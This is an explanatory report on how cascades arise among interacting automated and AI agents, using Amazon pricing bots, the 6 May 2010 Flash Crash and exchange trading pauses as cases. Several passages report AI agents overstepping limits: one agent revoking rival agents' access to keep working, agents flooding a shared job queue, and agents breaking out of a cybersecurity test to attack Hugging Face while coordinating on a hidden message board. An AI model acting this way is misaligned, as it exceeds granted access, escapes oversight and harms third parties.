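# Self-imposed halts and central referees for containing cascades among interacting AI agents

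## How cascades among automated agents start, and who can stop them

Automated agents are programs that act without waiting for a person to approve each step. They set prices, place orders, route data and, increasingly, respond to what other programs have just done. This is usually uneventful, but sometimes one program's response triggers a second program, which triggers the first again, and the chain leads to an outcome that none of the owners intended.

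A harmless example ran on Amazon in the spring of 2011. Two booksellers each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, and each let a program set its price from the other's. Once a day the first program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, which made it the cheaper by a sliver. Some hours later the second set its own at 1.270589 times the first. Each round thus raised both prices by about 27%. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how the dearer copy climbed to the sum in the title before one seller cut its price to $106.23 and the other followed at $134.97. (At 27% a round, a book at $135 needs about 51 daily rounds, some seven weeks, to reach that peak.)

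Neither pricing rule was foolish by itself. The first seller wanted to be the cheapest. Eisen guesses that the second did not own the book and charged more because it would have had to buy the first seller's copy to fill an order. Neither program checked whether the resulting price made sense.

A *cascade* is a chain of reactions in which the actions of some agents trigger the actions of others, so that the total effect far exceeds the first disturbance. Its causes lie as much in the interactions between agents as in the agents themselves, so testing each agent separately can miss them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They were writing about LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and carries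 them out through software tools, but the point applies equally to the booksellers' programs, which could only multiply.

A cascade can also begin with many agents acting at once. Agents that run on the same model and receive similar inputs tend to act alike, so one event may trigger hundreds of first actions where a more varied group would have produced a few. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a shared queue of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and one run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England,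 has warned of the same danger in finance, where agents that respond similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress" (quoted in Computer Weekly).

### Referees and limits

Either seller on Amazon could have ended the spiral alone, because only two were involved. When thousands of agents have different owners, one owner's withdrawal usually changes little. Then either someone with the power to stop everyone has to act, or many parties have to stop themselves.

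A *central referee* is a body or mechanism that can pause or slow every participant in a system at once. The standard example is a stock exchange, which can do this for trading on its own venue. The Bank of England is considering broader measures, including circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market, according to Seers (2026). Whether a system has a referee depends on where one draws its boundary. A company that controls the configuration and deployment of all its agents is the referee among them, which is the situation Reid and colleagues study. Once those agents deal with another company's agents, neither company controls both groups.

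A *self-imposed limit* is a rule a party uses to restrict or stop only its own agents. A *mandated self-limit* is a self-imposed limit that a law or contract requires each party to have. The mandate makes adoption more likely, but it does not give anyone a way to stop all the agents at once.

Limits of both sorts come in several kinds, and they differ in what they leave behind:

| Kind of limit | What it does | What remains afterwards |
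|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Caps the number of actions in a given time | The agent continues, more slowly |
| Position or spending cap | Caps how much an agent may hold, owe or spend | The agent continues below the cap |
| Halt | Blocks new actions until a restart condition holds | The agent's position or state, unchanged |
| Kill switch | Stops the agent or system at once and usually cancels its pending actions | The position, with no agent to manage it |
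| Forced exit | Closes the position, as a *stop-loss* does when it sells once the price falls to a set level | No position, and one more sale in the market |

A forced exit, such as a stop-loss, is a precaution for the trading firm that uses it, but unlike a halt, it adds selling when prices are already falling. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compared the two responses in a simulated market where hundreds of agents traded one stock according to decisions previously recorded from language models. When agents stopped trading after losing 3%, their losses no longer contributed to the fall. When they sold at that threshold instead, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because the first sales pushed other agents past their own thresholds.

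Limits differ in who sets them, who or what triggers them, and whom they stop. The *trigger* is the measured condition that sets off the limit, such as a price fall within a minute. With an exchange's pause, the exchange or its regulator writes the rule, a price movement triggers it, and everyone on the venue stops. The traders whose orders moved the price may have had no say in the rule and no wish to trigger it. With a mandated self-limit, a legislature or regulator sets the requirement, the firm's own software detects the condition, and only that firm's agents stop. Because a trigger depends only on a measurement, anyone who can move the measured quantity can set off someone else's limit.

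An agent with administrator rights can evidently act as a referee even though nobody appointed it. Anthropic placed three copies of a model on a shared codebase and instructed each to translate it into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Some runs ended by force, when one agent revoked the others' access and carried on. Nobody had set a rule for such a stop in advance, and the agent that imposed it was a party to the dispute and the only one allowed to continue. Other runs ended in a truce, in which all three agreed on a resolution, often by standing down. The split varied sharply by model. Truces ended 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle at all.

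*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a more orderly design for closed markets in which AI agents trade services. Its circuit breakers respond to indicators such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents or one group controlling an unusual share of resources. The tiered responses range from raising transaction costs or imposing rate limits on particular fast-moving agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Trading resumes in full only after someone has classified the anomaly and, where necessary, contained it. This design requires a market with an operator and a boundary, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that centralised oversight may not be possible in large multi-agent systems.

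### How far one action spreads

The simple model below illustrates what limits can achieve. It leaves out nearly everything about real agents except the *reaction number*, R, which is the average number of further actions that one action triggers.

Each action triggers R more on average, those trigger R × R more, and so on. Including the first action, the total is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1. The total is two actions when R = 0.5, five when R = 0.8, and twenty when R = 0.95. If a hundred similar agents react to the same news, the chain starts with a hundred actions and these totals are a hundred times as large. Above R = 1 the sum has no limit and the cascade grows, although a particular chain may still die out early by chance.

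Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated this number, which they call the branching ratio, for futures on the S&P 500 share index (contracts to buy or sell the index later at a price fixed now). They fitted a model to about 24 million price changes between 1998 and 2010. In the model, some changes arrive at a steady background rate in response to outside news, and every change temporarily raises the rate of further ones. The ratio also equals the share of price changes that are reactions to earlier price changes. It was about 0.3 in 1998 and above 0.7 from 2007 on. By the formula, the total number of price changes produced by one outside event rose from 1.4 to more than 3.3. The estimate assumes that news arrives evenly within windows of 10 to 30 minutes, so the model could mistake a burst of real news for reactions to earlier price changes.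 It also counts small and large price changes alike. The trend is more persuasive than the exact level, and the data are old.

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) applies the same calculation to LLM agents that start helpers, which start helpers of their own, but counts only those that inherit authority to act. If each authorised agent starts ten helpers and one helper in twenty receives authority, R is 0.5, and the expected number of authorised agents is two, including the original. R can stay low despite a great deal of activity if most of that activity cannot trigger anything consequential.

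In practice, growth above R = 1 eventually stops. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), which models how claims multiply in groups of LLM agents, notes that cascades are capped by the number of agents in the group, the limited room each has for text, and the limited depth of the task. This cap may be too high to prevent harm, as in a market where the cascade stops only when everyone inclined to sell has sold.

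Counting actions without regard to their size is also a simplification, as the booksellers' case shows. Each price change triggered exactly one more, so R was 1, but the size of the changes grew by 27% a round. When actions differ in size, the growth of their combined size per round matters more than their number.

Suppose a share f of the agents (the *adoption share*) has a limit that removes a fraction e of their reactions. Agents without the limit still produce R(1 − f) reactions and agents with it produce Rf(1 − e), for a total of R(1 − fe). The cascade stops growing only if this total is below 1, so fe must be greater than 1 − 1/R.

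Suppose a good limit removes nine reactions in ten, so e = 0.9. If R is 1.5, the limit must remove more than a third of all reactions, so about 37% of agents need to have it. If R is 3, it must remove more than two thirds, and the share of agents rises to about 74%. At R = 10 every agent needs the limit, and above that even universal adoption can't contain the cascade unless the limit removes a larger share of reactions.

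Even without a referee, limiting only some of the agents can stop a cascade from growing. With R = 1.5, limiting just over a third of them is enough. Partial adoption also shrinks cascades that were not growing. With R = 0.8, limiting half the agents lowers R to 0.44 and the total from five actions to fewer than two. But the formula assumes that limited and unlimited agents react equally often. If a fifth of the agents produce four fifths of the reactions, limiting just that fifth lowers an R of 3 to 0.84, which is enough to stop the growth. If the owners of those agents refuse limits, limiting all the others lowers R only to about 2.5.

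Owners are also quite likely to refuse limits on their agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if rigorous safety checks make an agent slower and costlier to run, safer agents will lose business to the others. An owner who refuses a limit also benefits from the limits that competitors accept.

### When a limit feeds the cascade

Every agent that stopped in the cases described so far would have made things worse by continuing to react. Many other agents are *absorbers*, whose actions offset a disturbance, such as traders who buy when others sell. Absorbers supply much of a market's *liquidity*, the amount that can be traded at once without moving the price much. They also have good reason to set limits on themselves, because buying in a falling market is risky.

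Suppose each sale triggers 0.8 further sales on average (R = 0.8), so that one sale leads to five in total and the cascade dies out. Then prices move sharply, and half the absorbers, the agents that buy what others are selling, halt. With half the usual buying, each sale moves the price twice as far. If sellers react in proportion to the price move, each sale also triggers twice as many further sales, and R rises to 1.6. A disturbance that the market would have absorbed now grows, even though each halt may have been prudent for the firm that made it.

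On the same assumptions, R reaches 1 when only a fifth of the absorbers have gone. Spreading a limit evenly does not solve the problem either. If half the sellers and half the absorbers halt, a given price move triggers half as many sales, but each sale moves the price twice as far, so R does not change. A limit's effect therefore depends on which agents it stops. A pause on everybody is different, because no sale reaches the market while the pause lasts, and the missing buyers do no harm until trading restarts.

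The doubling in this example is invented, but the mechanism is real. In their simulation, Wang and Saxena made the price impact of a sale rise up to fivefold with recent volatility, because liquidity thinned in that way during the US flash crash of 6 May 2010.

Outside markets, the counterpart of an absorber is often spare capacity or an essential service. A consortium of practitioners that advises the Bank of England discussed this in February, and the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record one worry about kill switches: a switch that shuts off a faulty system might at the same time block payments across the financial system. (These are members' views and not the Bank's policy.)

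*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, opens with an imaginary disaster in July 2028. A minor bug takes down a large internet provider, and its customers' agents start up servers at rival cloud firms. The rivals' agents mistake the surge for a cyberattack, lock out new customers and throttle existing ones. Companies switch to servers on their own premises, electricity demand jumps, and the utilities' agents impose rolling blackouts. Retail investors' trading agents then rush to trade on the turmoil. Nearly every step before the trading is a protective limit. The lockouts protect the cloud firms and the blackouts protect the grid, but each shifts the load to somebody else. In the story, restoring some order takes a temporary shutdown of all markets and a huge repair effort. The details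 are invented and open to dispute, as the essay acknowledges, but the story correctly shows that turning work away removes it from the system only if it does not turn up elsewhere.

### Why delay matters

Even a well-aimed, widely adopted limit can take effect too late. With R = 3, one action has grown to 4 in total after one round of reactions, to 13 after two, and to 121 after four. If a round takes a day, as it did for the booksellers, a person who checks the listing once a week could have stopped the cascade before it did much harm. If a round takes a second, most of the damage will be done before a limit that needs five seconds can take effect. Clock time matters only because it determines how many rounds pass before the cascade is stopped.

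When many agents react to a single event, there may be no rounds to count. In the market that Wang and Saxena simulated, each agent made a decision every 240 seconds, at staggered times. After a fake headline, nearly all of them sold their whole holding within one such cycle, faster than the traders who buy underpriced shares could absorb the orders. The simulation included the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks, but the pause never triggered in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. It compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and because the orders arrived over four minutes, the average fell along with the price. A simpler rule froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after the first sharp fall, without waiting for a language model to respond. With 400 agents, it held the average fall to 1.1% instead of about 9.6%. It worked partly because it froze the selling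 agents but not the buyers. It also helped that every agent in the simulation carried the rule.

Human judgement is slower than any of this. Seers reports Breeden as saying that relying on a person to approve every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. Members of the consortium said in February that AI agents may shorten decision times enough to strain kill switches and circuit breakers. Delegation adds another delay, because the tasks an agent has handed out can keep running after the agent stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want any system for interrupting agents to track every process that an agent has started or delegated.

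### When nobody can pause everyone

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June propose that supervisors shift from asking whether each firm can deploy its AI safely to asking whether the wider system can observe, test and contain the agents' behaviour. Members thought trouble might spread within minutes of an outage at a shared provider.

Finance at least has exchanges and supervisors, but in other systems nobody can pause everyone. One asset may trade on many venues under different rules, internet traffic crosses networks with different owners, and states that attack each other's computers have no referee above them. The practical question is whether local limits are enough in such systems.

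By the arithmetic above, well-placed limits on a minority of agents can be enough when R is only modestly above 1, but recent incidents give some reason to doubt that self-imposed limits would hold. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups, and cites OpenAI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. One of them gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. If agents treat one another's misconduct as permission, limits that rely on each agent's own judgement can fail in many agents at once. Anderson is cautious about how strong this effect is, because the agents that found the group's hidden message board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

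## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010: an exchange's pause and the firms' own pauses

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes and recovered nearly all of the loss in about the next 15 minutes, with no news to explain either move. During those minutes, one exchange halted a market for everyone, another slowed trading on its own venue while its rivals carried on, and many trading firms halted only their own programs. The Flash Crash therefore allows a comparison between a referee's pause and self-imposed ones on the same afternoon.

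Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures markets, investigated the crash together. Their findings of 30 September 2010 remain the official account and are collected with related documents on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. All times here are New York time.

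### A sale with no price limit

The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index then worth about $55,000. Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 p.m. the standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion, the CFTC and SEC staff found. At 2:32 a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute. It had no instruction about price or how long the sale should take.

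The 9% rule was a self-imposed rate limit, meant to make the seller a small enough part of the trading that it would be unlikely to swamp the buyers. But because the cap was a share of volume, it rose when trading became frantic, which is when a fixed cap would start to bind. On 6 May, the first 75,000 contracts sold in about 20 minutes. When the same fund group ran a sale of this size within the previous year, using manual orders together with programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 took more than five hours.

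At first there were enough buyers to absorb the selling. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long, bought some of the contracts, as did investors who wanted to keep them. Arbitrageurs bought futures and immediately sold the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the whole index and trades like a share. This arbitrage keeps futures and share prices in line, but it also moved the selling pressure from the futures market into the share market.

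The high-frequency traders soon held about 3,300 contracts, as many as they were willing to, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold some 2,000 of them. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, because the firms were quickly reselling contracts to one another and few reached anyone who meant to keep them. These trades counted as volume, so the fund group's program sold faster.

For a rough estimate of this loop's strength, suppose each contract the program sold changed hands k times within the next minute. The program would then sell 0.09 × k more contracts for each one it had sold, and this number is the loop's reaction number, R. With k = 5, R is 0.45 and each initial sale leads to about 1.8 sales in total. The loop could sustain itself only if each contract changed hands more than eleven times in that minute. It probably made the selling heavier without being able to sustain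 itself, and the rest of the cascade came from traders who sold because the price was falling.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) shows the shortage of traders willing to absorb the selling. It uses records of E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May that identify the account on each side. The study classified accounts as intermediaries if they bought and sold all day without building up large positions on the three days before the crash, then examined what the same accounts did on 6 May. Their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, against a sale of 75,000. Because the method did not require accounts to keep their holdings small on the day of the crash, that low ceiling reflects how much the intermediaries would take on rather than how they were selected.

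Kirilenko and colleagues also compared, second by second, how the intermediaries' holdings moved with the price. During the crash, this relationship stayed the same as on the days before for the high-frequency traders, but changed for the slower intermediaries, whom the researchers call Market Makers. Both groups were still net buyers as prices fell. As a group, the high-frequency traders kept trading in the futures market as they had all week rather than withdrawing, but the sale was more than ten times larger than they could absorb within their usual small positions.

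The seller, the fund group Waddell & Reed, rejected the blame. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports its defence that 75,000 contracts were about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the price had risen during part of its sale. Both points are weaker than they look. The day's volume counts a contract each time it changes hands, so it greatly overstates how much the market could absorb within 20 minutes. The price rise came during the recovery, when the program was still selling. The American government later alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by spoofing (placing orders he intended to cancel), but researchers dispute that this mattered much.

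### The last second and the five that followed

In the fourteen seconds to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day.

*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) gives the exchange's own account of the final second. Duffy, executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), testified to a committee of Congress five days after the crash. The E-mini was trading just under 1070 points when several firms sold it down to 1062. That price triggered a stop-loss order for 150 contracts, which pushed the price to 1058.25 and triggered a second order of the same size, which took it to 1056. Together the two orders were worth about $16 million, a trivial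 sum in this market on a normal day, but they moved the index future by more than half a per cent.

The CME had built a safeguard against chains of this sort, called Stop Price Logic. It checks whether the stop orders triggered by a price move would trade too far from the current price. For the E-mini, the threshold was 6 points. When a chain of stop orders would cross the threshold, the exchange pauses matching for five seconds. During the pause, traders can cancel or change their orders and enter new ones that name a price. Trading then restarts with the same kind of auction that opens the day, in which the accumulated orders trade at a single price.

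The mechanism triggered at 2:45:28. The CME acted as a true central referee, because the E-mini trades only on its electronic platform and traders had nowhere else to trade that contract during the pause. But the trigger was narrow, responding to chains of stop orders rather than to ordinary falls, however steep. The price had already fallen by around 5% since 2:41 without setting it off, and the pause came only after the price dropped 12.75 points in half a second.

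Trading resumed at 2:45:33 with buyers offering 1056.50 and sellers asking 1056.75. Three minutes later the price was 1097. By 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop.

### The firms' own pauses

A second crisis, in individual shares, began at about 2:45 and grew worse while the futures were already recovering. The CFTC and SEC staff interviewed large trading firms to find out why. Many of these firms ran programs that automatically stopped trading when prices left a preset range or the incoming data looked wrong. The plunge in the index had just set off many of these halts at almost the same time.

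Once a program had halted, people at the firm had to decide whether to restart it, and they had good reasons to wait. They could reasonably suspect that the price moves were data errors, because heavy traffic was delaying some price feeds that afternoon. Firms named the reliability of data as their main concern. The fall might also have pushed the firm close to its own limits on positions or losses. So many unrelated securities were falling together that some staff feared a disaster had happened that they had not yet heard about.

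The rule that let exchanges cancel obviously erroneous trades was meant to repair the damage afterwards, but it also made it riskier for firms to absorb the selling during the crash. Suppose a firm buys a share at $15 that cost $40 at 2:40, and protects itself by selling a similar amount of futures. If the exchange later cancels the purchase, the firm is left with only the futures sale, which has lost money because the market has since risen. That evening the exchanges cancelled trades made 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. The purchase at $15 would have been cancelled and one at $17 would have stood, but nobody could have known at 2:46 where the cutoff would be.

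Market-making firms stood to gain very little by comparison, since they typically earn a fraction of a cent per share. Some widened their quotes, offering to buy only at lower prices and to sell only at higher ones. Some offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number left the market altogether. Others switched to manual trading and could keep up with only some of their usual securities.

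Wholesalers normally fill small investors' orders from their own holdings, away from the exchanges. That afternoon, many of them began forwarding most or all of these orders to the exchanges, where few buyers remained. This reduced the wholesalers' own risk but gave the exchanges extra sell orders when they could least handle them.

Each halt rested on the assumption that the market could do without the firm that made it, which was true of any one firm. But the staff concluded that a liquidity crisis can develop when many participants withdraw together, even if the withdrawal of any one of them would hardly matter. The firms had not coordinated, and they used different combinations of signals, but prices across nearly the whole market fell several per cent in minutes, which was extreme enough to set off most of their triggers at once.

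These halts mostly stopped the firms that had been absorbing the selling, while most sellers carried on. Retail investors' stop-loss orders and orders to sell at any available price had no built-in halt. They kept arriving after the index had begun to recover, when there were few buyers. For some shares, only stub quotes remained. Market makers had to quote a buying price and a selling price at all times, and a firm that did not want to trade could comply by offering to buy at one cent or sell at $100,000. Nobody expected these quotes to be used. When the other orders ran out, incoming orders traded against the stub quotes, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had cost about $40, sold for a cent.

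The damage was extreme but limited to a small share of trading. About two billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 98% of them at prices within 10% of their 2:40 levels. The exceptions included more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those levels.

The CME's pause ended for every trader at once, with an auction that gathered buyers and sellers, while each firm ended its own halt whenever somebody there felt satisfied. A firm that came back early risked being the only buyer in a falling share, so each had a reason to let others go first. Most prices were sensible again by shortly after 3:00, as firms finished their checks and returned, but no rule had required them to return then or at any other time.

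### An exchange that slowed down alone

American share markets had a central rule for halting all trading, but it did not trigger during the crash. Earlier in the day, a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average would have caused a halt, but by mid-afternoon the threshold was 20%. Duffy testified that the Dow's fall stopped just short of 10%, less than half the fall required. The exchanges had designed the rule after the crash of 1987, and it did not account for how fast prices fell.

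The New York Stock Exchange had its own price thresholds, called liquidity replenishment points. When the price of a share moved too far too quickly, the exchange suspended automatic trading in that share and switched to a slower procedure in which people on its floor could look for orders on the other side. The exchange was a referee on its own venue, since the slowdown applied to everybody who traded there. But the same shares also traded on other exchanges and electronic platforms, which did not slow down. Federal rules normally obliged brokers to respect the best price on any exchange, but made an exception for quotes that could not be traded against automatically, so routing programs could send orders elsewhere.

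The slowdown therefore worked like a self-imposed limit for the market as a whole, because the New York Stock Exchange could slow trading only on its own venue.

Duffy argued that the slowdown deepened the decline in certain shares by diverting orders to less liquid electronic venues. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) supports this by comparing the times when New York slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture with the times of the lows in those shares, which came while the futures were rallying. The timing fits his explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, in which the buyers in a share vanish and their absence causes both the slowdown and the low.

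The CME also had an interest in the matter, as it was defending its own market and recommending its own safeguard to others. And shares and funds could evidently collapse without New York's slowdown diverting orders elsewhere. Kirilenko and colleagues cite work by Madhavan, who found that exchange-traded funds, which include SPY, made up a disproportionate part of the trades that the exchanges later cancelled. These funds traded mostly on electronic venues that had no such slowdown.

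The slowdown may still have made the fall deeper in particular shares, by removing the venue where buyers were most likely to be found while leaving sellers free to go elsewhere. This effect is hard to measure because it depends on how the diverted orders would have fared in New York, where the exchange had slowed trading precisely because orders were running short. An order that stayed and waited may well have done better than one that left. The problem was that the venues did not all slow the same shares together. If they had, the routing programs would have had no faster venue to send orders to. Regulators concluded that individual shares should have a common pause on every exchange.

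### Did five seconds end the crash?

The usual account of 6 May is that the CME's pause stopped the crash, and the sequence of a fall, a halt and a rebound suggests it. The exchange has said much the same from the start. Duffy testified that futures and shares fell almost in step until the pause, after which the futures stopped falling and the shares did not. He added that some individual shares kept falling for minutes in markets that had no such mechanism. When the CFTC and SEC staff published their findings, CME Group (2010) replied that the pause had let participants supply the liquidity that led to the rally. The staff were a little more reserved. They reported that selling pressure eased in part and buying interest grew during the five-second pause, and that prices stabilised when trading resumed.

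Duffy's testimony also contains the best reason to doubt that the pause started the recovery. In its tick-by-tick description of the last second, the price reaches 1056, then "renewed buying from multiple firms absorbed the volume" and the market starts to rise from its low. The testimony mentions the pause only after this. If it describes events in the order they happened, buyers had begun to return before the exchange acted. The events were within about a second of one another, so their order is hard to be sure of, but the market may already have been turning when the pause began.

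A second difficulty is that the mechanism triggers only when a few orders have pushed a thin market an unusual distance, and prices tend to bounce after such moves. Some rebound would often follow even if the exchange did nothing. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) observed that the pause came precisely when the E-mini reached its low for the day, but this timing does not prove that the pause caused the rebound.

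The recovery cannot have come from the original seller leaving the market, because the fund group's program sold more contracts after the pause than before it. It had sold about 35,000 by 2:45, and it sold the remaining 40,000 after the low, finishing at about 2:51 while prices were climbing. If the pause helped, it did so by bringing back traders willing to absorb the selling or by breaking the chain of stop orders.

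Fairly direct evidence shows that the absorbers came back. When the pause was triggered, the gap between the best buy and sell offers had widened to 6.5 points, 26 times its usual size. When trading restarted, it was back to 0.25. The reopening price was only three quarters of a point above the low, so the auction did not lift the market. But a seller could now find a buyer at a nearby price. In the simple model's terms, each sale moved the price less and so triggered fewer further sales.

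We can't know from this one case whether the gap would have closed as fast without the pause. Waddell & Reed said in its defence that the gap had been wide for less than a second, but that is to be expected, because the exchange then stopped the market.

The comparison with shares, on which Duffy relied heavily, is weaker than it seems. SPY had no pause and recovered shortly after the futures did. This could mean either that a pause was unnecessary or that arbitrageurs transmitted the recovery from the futures, in which case SPY benefited from the CME's pause. Individual shares are also a poor comparison because they were already less liquid than the index future, as Duffy said, and their absorbers had halted.

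A rival account of the crash also centres on arbitrage. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, analysed high-frequency data and found what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down. When that happens, a large seller on one venue has to rely only on the buyers there, which is expensive. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they report that prices on different venues stopped matching just before the crash, and that the first shares to lose their arbitrage links were also the first to crash. On this view, the decisive absorbers of selling in the futures market were the arbitrageurs, who normally connect that market to buyers elsewhere.

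This is harder to reconcile with the idea that the pause helped. For five seconds, the halt stopped anyone from trading futures against shares, which cut the link that Menkveld and Yueshen consider vital. Any benefit must have outweighed that harm. However, their evidence does not readily suggest another cause for the rebound. As Kirilenko and colleagues summarise it, the relationship between the E-mini and SPY may have remained broken during the recovery too, which makes it hard to credit the recovery to arbitrageurs returning.

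The pause probably did some good. It stopped a chain of stop-loss orders at a point where 150 contracts could move the index by several points, and the market was far more liquid when it reopened than when it paused. The evidence doesn't show that the pause turned the market round. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that regulators' advisers thought the pause had worked well that day but that five seconds might be too short if major news were behind the fall. Traders need time after such news to work out what a contract is worth, and no such news was behind the fall on 6 May.

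A better test would use many pauses instead of one. The CME's mechanism triggered dozens of times across its markets in 2010, mostly in energy and farm products. One could compare how prices moved after those pauses with how they moved after similarly sharp moves that fell just short of the trigger. If prices rebounded similarly in both cases, the timing of the five-second pause on 6 May would look like a coincidence.

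## Trading pauses imposed by exchanges since 2010

The five-second pause on 6 May 2010 was one event in one futures contract. After that afternoon's crash, American regulators adopted two rules that cover shares on every exchange. Under these rules, exchanges have paused individual shares tens of thousands of times, and they stopped the whole market on four days in March 2020. China introduced a market-wide halt in 2016 and dropped it within a week. Having so many pauses to study makes it easier to judge what a central referee achieves, and some of the pauses themselves caused trouble.

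### The two American mechanisms

The older mechanism stops everything. A *market-wide circuit breaker* compares the S&P 500 share index with its closing level on the previous day and halts share and options trading across the country if the index has fallen too far. The current thresholds, from the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), are:

| Fall since the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
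|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | Halt of at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% (Level 2) | Halt of at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each stop trading only once a day. If trading resumes after a 7% fall and the index keeps falling, the next halt comes at 13%. Traders can enter and cancel orders during a halt, and the exchange that lists a share then restarts trading in it with an auction.

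Regulators reached these numbers by trial and error. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) traces the rule to 1988, when its thresholds were set in Dow Jones index points instead of percentages. By 27 October 1997, share prices had risen so much that the first threshold, 350 points, amounted to a fall of only 4.5%. The exchanges halted trading for 30 minutes that day, and after they reopened, the index kept falling to the second threshold of 550 points, or 7%. Regulators then switched to percentages but set the first threshold at 10%, which the 2010 crash did not reach. The present thresholds date from 2012, and a fall like the one in 2010, which the SEC puts at 9%, would now halt trading.

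The newer mechanism, *Limit Up-Limit Down*, works on one share at a time. It binds every venue that trades the share, so orders cannot escape to a faster exchange as they could in 2010. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the steps:

1. Central computers average the share's trade prices over the previous five minutes. This average is the reference price. After 30 seconds they replace it, but only if the new average is at least 1% away from the old.
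2. They set a band around the reference price. It is 5% either way for shares above $3 in the main indices of large companies and 10% for most other shares above $3. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and many bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.
3. Nobody can trade outside the band. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell drops to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top, the share enters a *limit state*.
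4. The orders at the edge then have 15 seconds to trade, or their owners can cancel them. If any remain, the listing exchange pauses the share everywhere for five minutes. It can add another five, according to the LULD Plan website.

A large company's share with a reference price of $25 has a price band of $23.75 to $26.25. A selling program might fill the buy orders at $24.80, $24.40 and $24, then offer its last 5,000 shares at $23.75, the lowest price it may accept. Trading continues if buyers take all 5,000 within 15 seconds, but pauses if they take only 4,900 and the seller leaves the rest on offer.

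Most limit states end without a pause. The LULD Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states in 2025, of which 10,763 (11.1%) became pauses, about 43 per trading day. Some of the others ended because sellers cancelled their orders, and some prices would have recovered without the 15-second wait, so the wait does not explain every limit state that ended without a pause.

A band around a recent average catches only fast moves. If a share falls steadily by 1% a minute, it stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average, and at most about 3.5% below a reference price that is due for an update. It loses 18% in 20 minutes without touching a 5% band. This is also why the pause never triggered in Wang and Saxena's simulated market. The market-wide breaker catches slow falls because it measures them from the previous day's close, which stays fixed. Letting a single share fall slowly is partly intended,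 since the share price of a company that has published terrible results should be able to drop.

### 24 August 2015: pauses that hid prices

The first market-wide sell-off under Limit Up-Limit Down came on the morning of 24 August 2015, after sharp falls abroad. The New York Stock Exchange's own review, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), found that exchanges declared 1,278 pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. Of these, 1,061 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that, like SPY, hold a basket of securities. The pauses were concentrated in a minority of these products. The SEC found that 80% had no pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, and Wilson and colleagues counted 79 that paused five times or more.

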